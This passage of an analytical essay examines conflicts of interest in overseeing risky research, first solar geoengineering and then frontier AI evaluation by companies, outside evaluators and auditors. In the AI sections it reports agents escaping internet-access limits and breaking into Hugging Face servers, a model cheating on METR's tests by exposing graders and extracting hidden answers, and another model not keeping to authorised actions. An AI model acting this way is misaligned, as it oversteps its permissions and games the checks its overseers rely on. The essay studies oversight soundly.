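An advisory committee helped to stop Harvard's SCoPEx project, which planned to release a small amount of calcium carbonate dust. The Indigenous Saami people opposed a test flight planned in Sweden, and in 2021 the committee recommended postponing it until the researchers had consulted the public there. Harvard suspended the flight and later abandoned the project. Advice that sets a project back this far is good evidence that a committee is willing to give unwelcome answers.

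ARIA has the most detailed protections. According to ARIA, every team it funds must sign a binding pledge to publish its experimental data and to license its patents free of charge for research. A patent holder could still profit from commercial use, so the pledge reduces the financial interest but does not remove it. An oversight committee scrutinises plans for outdoor experiments. ARIA pays the committee's members a fixed rate whatever they recommend and publishes their potential conflicts of interest. Members may criticise ARIA's funding decisions in public.

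The committee still lacks some of the independence that the researchers gave auditors in Gujarat. ARIA set it up and approves its terms of reference. The agency's chief executive makes the final decision on funding, and reminded the members of this in a December 2025 letter about an experiment on Arctic sea ice. Committee member Shuchi Talati founded an organisation concerned with solar geoengineering. In *A Note on Joining the Oversight Committee for ARIA Program*, Talati (2024) says that such research must be rigorously governed, with the public interest at its core. Her organisation would have less to do if the subject disappeared, but that doesn't obviously bias her towards judging any one experiment safe or dangerous.

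### Mount Pinatubo

Researchers can test their climate models against volcanic eruptions, which are smaller in scale than decades of aerosol injection. The University of Chicago's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* describes how sulphur gases from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines measurably cooled the planet for more than a year. Soon after the eruption, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA used a climate model to forecast cooling of about half a degree Celsius, and temperatures then fell by roughly that much. When a later model reproduces the cooling, this is weaker evidence that it is accurate, because its builders already knew the result.

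The Pinatubo eruption is much weaker evidence about long-term injection. The oceans take decades to adjust to a change in sunlight, so rainfall in the year after an eruption may be a poor guide to rainfall after fifty years of cooling. If aircraft kept adding sulphur, much of it would collect on existing droplets, and the larger droplets would reflect less light per tonne and fall out sooner. Pinatubo's particles also disappeared before they could mask much greenhouse warming, so the eruption didn't show what would happen if injection stopped suddenly.

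The comparison is even weaker for Stardust's particles. Vattioni lists evidence from eruptions among the reasons researchers settled on sulphate. He told SRM360 that working out how natural sulphate and polar clouds affect ozone took decades of international research, and that a new particle would need a similar effort.

### Do the models check one another?

In their reply to Kravitz, Lederer and colleagues compare their paper with six earlier studies. Two used the AER 2-D model and a third used a model that includes AER 2-D's treatment of aerosols, so an error in that treatment could appear in all three. They also tested their own model against AER 2-D, and told Kravitz that close agreement was "the expected outcome" because both models use the same standard equations. Such agreement can show that they programmed the equations correctly, but not that the equations describe the stratosphere.

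Models that treat aerosols differently would provide a better check. *Uncertainties of SAI efficiency and impacts* (2026) examines how estimates of the cooling and side effects of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) depend on the complexity of a model's aerosol treatment. A shared funder is unlikely to cause several groups to make the same programming mistake, but it could lead them all to study the same harms and neglect others.

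Researchers could test for bias more directly by sorting the field's papers by funding and by the authors' public stance. Guillemaud and colleagues sorted papers on insect-resistant crops by funding. Stardust's seven papers are too few to show a pattern, and three referees are too few to show how much opinions of the company affected the reviews. A journal could learn more by sending the same manuscript to a larger group of referees and removing the company's name from half of the copies, although specialists might guess who wrote it.

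## Advanced AI

Referees whom Stardust hadn't chosen reviewed the company's paper, and anyone could read their objections. The companies that build the most capable AI systems seldom face that kind of review. They usually choose which outsiders examine a system, decide what those outsiders can see, and make the main judgment about its safety themselves.

People fear that someone could use an AI system to make a biological weapon or to attack the computers a country depends on. They also fear that a system could pursue aims its developers never intended and evade their control. During internal tests at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around limits on their internet access and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it made the fear of losing control harder to dismiss.

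### Who assesses the danger

Developers write the main assessments and publish them as risk reports or in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. They also decide whether outsiders take part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the policies of three companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

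The best-known outside evaluators are small groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Most are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). They need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and a developer that dislikes their report can choose a different evaluator next time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their job as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them, and protecting against blind spots. Only the last task involves looking for dangers that the company hasn't mentioned.

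Several governments have set up institutes that test AI. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked at who did what in the institutes' three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows it running a model. An institute that does not run the models itself has to trust the results its partners report.

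Governments have interests here too. CNBC reports that President Trump was unwilling to impede an industry driving the economy and the stock market. A government institute has no product to sell, but its staff might know which answer the government would prefer.

### Reading a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published that July, shows how much of a safety argument can depend on the company's own judgement. Its summary makes three claims:

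1. Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already open to the public.
2. Anthropic assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk that a system acts against its developers' intentions.
3. Opus 5 shows no new alignment properties that cause concern.

Anthropic presumably wants readers to conclude that Opus 5 is about as safe as Fable 5. Outsiders can test the claim about capability fairly well by giving both models the same tasks, but the "very low" rating is Anthropic's own. The claim that nothing new appeared is only as reliable as the tests used to check it. If Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 missed a danger, its assessment of Opus 5 probably missed it too. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, small increases in risk could also add up without the company reporting an increase in any card.

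Anthropic describes the risk as "very low" without giving a number. Some people would use that phrase for a risk of 1 per cent, and others only for one in a million. However, nobody has a good method for calculating the figure, and a made-up one might mislead readers more than the phrase does.

A company can't reassure readers about its most capable model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes one such model in two versions with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the public version, has extra protections that stop it performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Reassurance about misuse of Fable partly depends on those protections, so it doesn't apply to Mythos.

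### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Outside evaluators have to make judgement calls too. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR tried to measure its "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the tests METR used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and METR's result depends on how one treats those attempts.

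| How a cheating attempt counts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle row has the widest interval, from under two working days to more than five working years, because excluding the cheating leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

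The most relevant figure depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried that a model could get around its developers' restrictions has good reason to treat finding a hidden answer as a skill, and the 11.3-hour figure excludes that skill.

Either a long or a short time horizon could suit OpenAI, because a long one impresses customers and a short one calms regulators. A company free to choose could use the long one in its advertising and the short one in its risk report. METR reduced its own discretion by having a standard rule for handling cheating and by publishing the results under the alternatives.

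METR concluded that Sol wouldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement had gone wrong, it based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Readers who see an independent evaluator's name on the conclusion could easily miss that some of the evidence came from the company being evaluated.

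METR also found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour and told METR about it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model might have learned to hide them. Both points are reasonable, but together they make it hard to say whether visible misbehaviour or a clean record would be better news. A clean record would be reassuring if evaluators knew that OpenAI's monitoring would have caught misbehaviour, which they could test by planting some. METR says that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't provide.

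OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". That warning lowers the value of METR's own evaluation, which makes the rest of its account of the arrangement easier to believe.

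### No agreed method

An engineer assessing a nuclear reactor can list most of the ways its parts might fail and estimate how often each failure occurs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach fits AI poorly because the same system can do an enormous range of things in settings nobody specified in advance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define them, and experts don't agree on what they are. Most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without giving probabilities.

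This leaves the assessor free to choose the scenarios, the model and the evidence, and to decide what the results mean after seeing them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of something similar. He says the model did so well on the formal tests for dangerous abilities that the tests could no longer rule those abilities out, and that Anthropic went ahead "on the basis of vibes". He argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, the company should presume the model has it or build a better test. Anthropic did admit that the tests had stopped being informative, and without that admission outsiders would have found the problem much harder to see.

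Mowshowitz also objects that much of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. The same problem affects Anthropic's index of the share of its research that AI leads. In September 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share at 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. Ratings that were equally inflated in both months would overstate Claude's share but still show a real rise, whereas a change in the models' standards could account for part of the rise. The high figure advertises Claude, and it also supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development. Anthropic could test the ratings by asking outside researchers, or a rival's model, to grade a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

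### Who gains if AI looks safe enough

AI companies want to sell their models, and investors want the companies to grow. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings. If an honest warning delayed a product and lowered the value of a trillion-dollar company by 5 per cent, shareholders would lose $50 billion. Those shareholders would include employees, who may work alongside the people writing the warning.

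Competition can bias risk assessments in a different way. If a company's staff believe that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, they may decide that holding back would lose them the market without making anyone safer. That is a reason to accept a risk and is not evidence about its size, but people who have already decided to go ahead have less reason to look hard for dangers.

Selection probably also affects companies' risk assessments. CNBC reports that Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers left Anthropic and voiced concern about existential threats. When worried employees leave a company, the remaining staff, who produce the next system card, are somewhat less worried on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

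### Who gains if AI looks dangerous

Critics suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing. A company that says its model could cripple a country's computers is also telling investors and military leaders that the model is very powerful. Marketing may be part of the motive, but it can't explain warnings from people who have no model to sell, or from employees who resigned over their concerns.

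Critics also charge that alarm about AI helps companies get the regulation they want. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. Under the bill, the government would have acted only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill 50 or more people or do $1 billion of damage. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda and draws attention away from more common harms. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would have more work if lawmakers followed the paper's advice to widen the range of harms examined. This interest gives readers more reason to question the authors' view of which harms matter most than to question their description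 of the bill, which readers can check against its text.

The law that Illinois passed in 2026 is some evidence against the charge that large AI companies seek regulation to hinder smaller rivals, because it imposes yearly audits only on large developers of the most advanced AI. A large company might still support a mild law in the hope of avoiding a strict one.

The most serious charge of bias is against the researchers who study the danger. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in the field themselves, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on human extinction relied on an unrepresentative moral outlook and neglected what other fields know about assessing risk. Cremer later wrote that some senior scholars had privately feared that researchers who criticized the field's central figures would lose their funding. If those scholars were right, findings that cast doubt on the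 danger would be rarer than the evidence warrants. Cremer and Kemp did, however, publish criticism that went against their own interests as researchers in the field.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and that the safety community then reinforces this belief. They add that forecasters overlap heavily with the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the gravest dangers and funds much of the research on that danger.

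In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks, the median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. According to the institute's 2023 report on the tournament, the experts were an unusual group, since about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

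That doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people who had concluded that AI was dangerous would naturally go to meetings where others took the danger seriously. The superforecasters may have underestimated the risk, because expecting little change works well on most questions but badly on an unprecedented one. The institute later found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that neither group's figure is reliable enough for this calculation, but their objection applies equally to a developer's claim that the risk is "very low".

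Evaluators would have no work if everybody thought AI harmless, but they also depend on access that they could lose by publishing an alarming report. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by someone who fears extinction from AI, argues that evaluators have ended up helping the companies. A commenter on the essay replied that lawmakers can regulate more easily if competent evaluators already exist, since the law then only has to make companies work with them. The commenter is right that evaluators could make regulation easier, but that would be a weak defence of any report that an evaluator had softened to keep its access.

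### Warnings that cost the company something

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The rating alone is only moderate evidence of candour, because a company that gains prestige from a high rating might give one too readily. The rating looks like a finding against interest in that OpenAI then limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But it also advertised those abilities, and OpenAI began releasing Astra with restrictions two days later.

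Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A company gives up far more by shelving a product than by giving it a frightening label, so this is better evidence that OpenAI will act on bad news. The decision also served the company in some ways, because a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product, and another break-in so soon after the attack on Hugging Face might have hurt OpenAI more than the delay. It is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI handles dangers that would soon hurt OpenAI than of how it would handle an unlikely disaster whose victims would mostly be other people.

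When rival companies test each other's models, they can produce findings that go against their own commercial interests. In August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some "concerning behavior". A company gains nothing in the market by praising a competitor's safety, so the praise deserves more weight than the criticism. But OpenAI was testing Anthropic's models in the same exercise, and each company may have been polite in the hope that the other would be too. Both were testing older models, and each said that its own latest release had improved.

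### Rules for independent evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must be able to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally to study its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they examine, how they examine it and how they present the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that AEF-1 would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose close family does.

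The rule on shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. An evaluator may hope for a job at the company or another contract. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ways of thinking about AI, which could produce a "monoculture". AI resembles particle physics in this respect, since the outsiders best able to judge a collider also belonged to the field.

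In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing whole companies as well as individual models. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The proposal grades audits from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

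So even in a good audit today, the auditor has to trust some of what the company says. An honest auditor therefore has reason to state the level clearly, while a company has reason to mention only that it passed. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and might gain if audits became common. It goes mildly against that interest to admit that the best audits can't yet be done.

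### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Charnock and colleagues call an assessment with this kind of access an embedded assessment. An evaluator who works inside a company can see whether its monitoring works, how its staff respond to alarms and how its models behave before outsiders can use them.

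Two earlier cases suggest what this access can add. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

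METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they included and left out. Few assessors describe such pressure so plainly. This risk influenced the report without OpenAI having to threaten anyone.

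Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. If Accenture displeased Anthropic, it could therefore lose that business as well as the evaluation fee. An open letter from evaluators says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

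In October Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's firm works in AI security, so he may have reason to want bigger audits, but the team's small size supports his objection.

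OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their scope is fairly narrow:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and has provisionally agreed to a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
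- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI says that these agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the staff's messages, can speak only to certain people, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest, though refusing such a sum is good evidence that money isn't its main concern.

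Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI told CNBC that it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. They may resent the company, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know what its evaluators needed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended protecting both whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and an evaluator inside a company depends on both protections.

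### What evaluators may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

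AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and an evaluator could pass them to a rival. But information about how a model works is often relevant to how dangerous it is. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company should have only a narrow right to remove sensitive details, and that the evaluator should tell readers whether the removals affect the conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is fairly close to this. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals limit its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

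Pressure on an evaluator to soften a report may do more harm than an open refusal to publish it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and that an evaluator recognises 90 of the dangerous ones and raises false alarms about 99 of the safe ones. If the companies block all 189 warnings, the published approvals remain as reliable as before, and only about 0.1 per cent of the approved models are dangerous. Readers who know that an evaluation took place can also learn from a missing report, since about 48 per cent of the models without one are dangerous. If the companies instead persuade the evaluator to turn half of the warnings into approvals, about 0.6 per cent of the approved models are dangerous, and readers can't tell which. Companies should therefore announce every evaluation before it starts, so that readers can tell when a report has been withheld.

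### Who appoints and who pays

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. But because the developer hires the auditor, an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year isn't fully independent.

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency approve evaluation organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The laws let the state keep out some unsuitable evaluators, but SB 813 does not require developers to use the approved ones. In the European Union, the code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators, but the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows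 that officials were still asking experts that summer what independence should require.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Six companies voluntarily signed the one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee its controls. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Reuters adds that it doesn't specify how to conduct the outside reviews, so companies and evaluators have to settle questions such as publication in their contracts.

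Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule requiring accreditation. Fortune disclosed this interest above the article, as it should have. The question is still a good one, and people with no commercial interest in the answer have asked it too.

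### Paying without choosing

Developers could pay for evaluations without picking the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, pollution auditors were assigned at random and paid centrally. American drug companies already pay fees that support the government's review of their medicines.

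Kalkar and colleagues also cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. An agency could lose its independence without lying outright, because each generous judgement made the next sale a little easier.

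A voluntary fund would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could gather the first contributions. Each evaluator's income would then come from several companies, so it would lose less income by offending one of them. But members could stop paying if the reports became too uncomfortable. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. A separate trust holds the board's money, but the board can't continue unless Meta keeps adding to the trust.

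A compulsory fund would have its own problems. The administrator might assign evaluators who don't understand a particular company's systems, and a government that disliked the results could put pressure on the administrator. The fund also couldn't create disinterested experts where few exist. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the money on training and new entrants, and adding people from outside the technology industry to evaluation teams. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, because an evaluator who hopes to be paid for fixing problems has a reason to find them.
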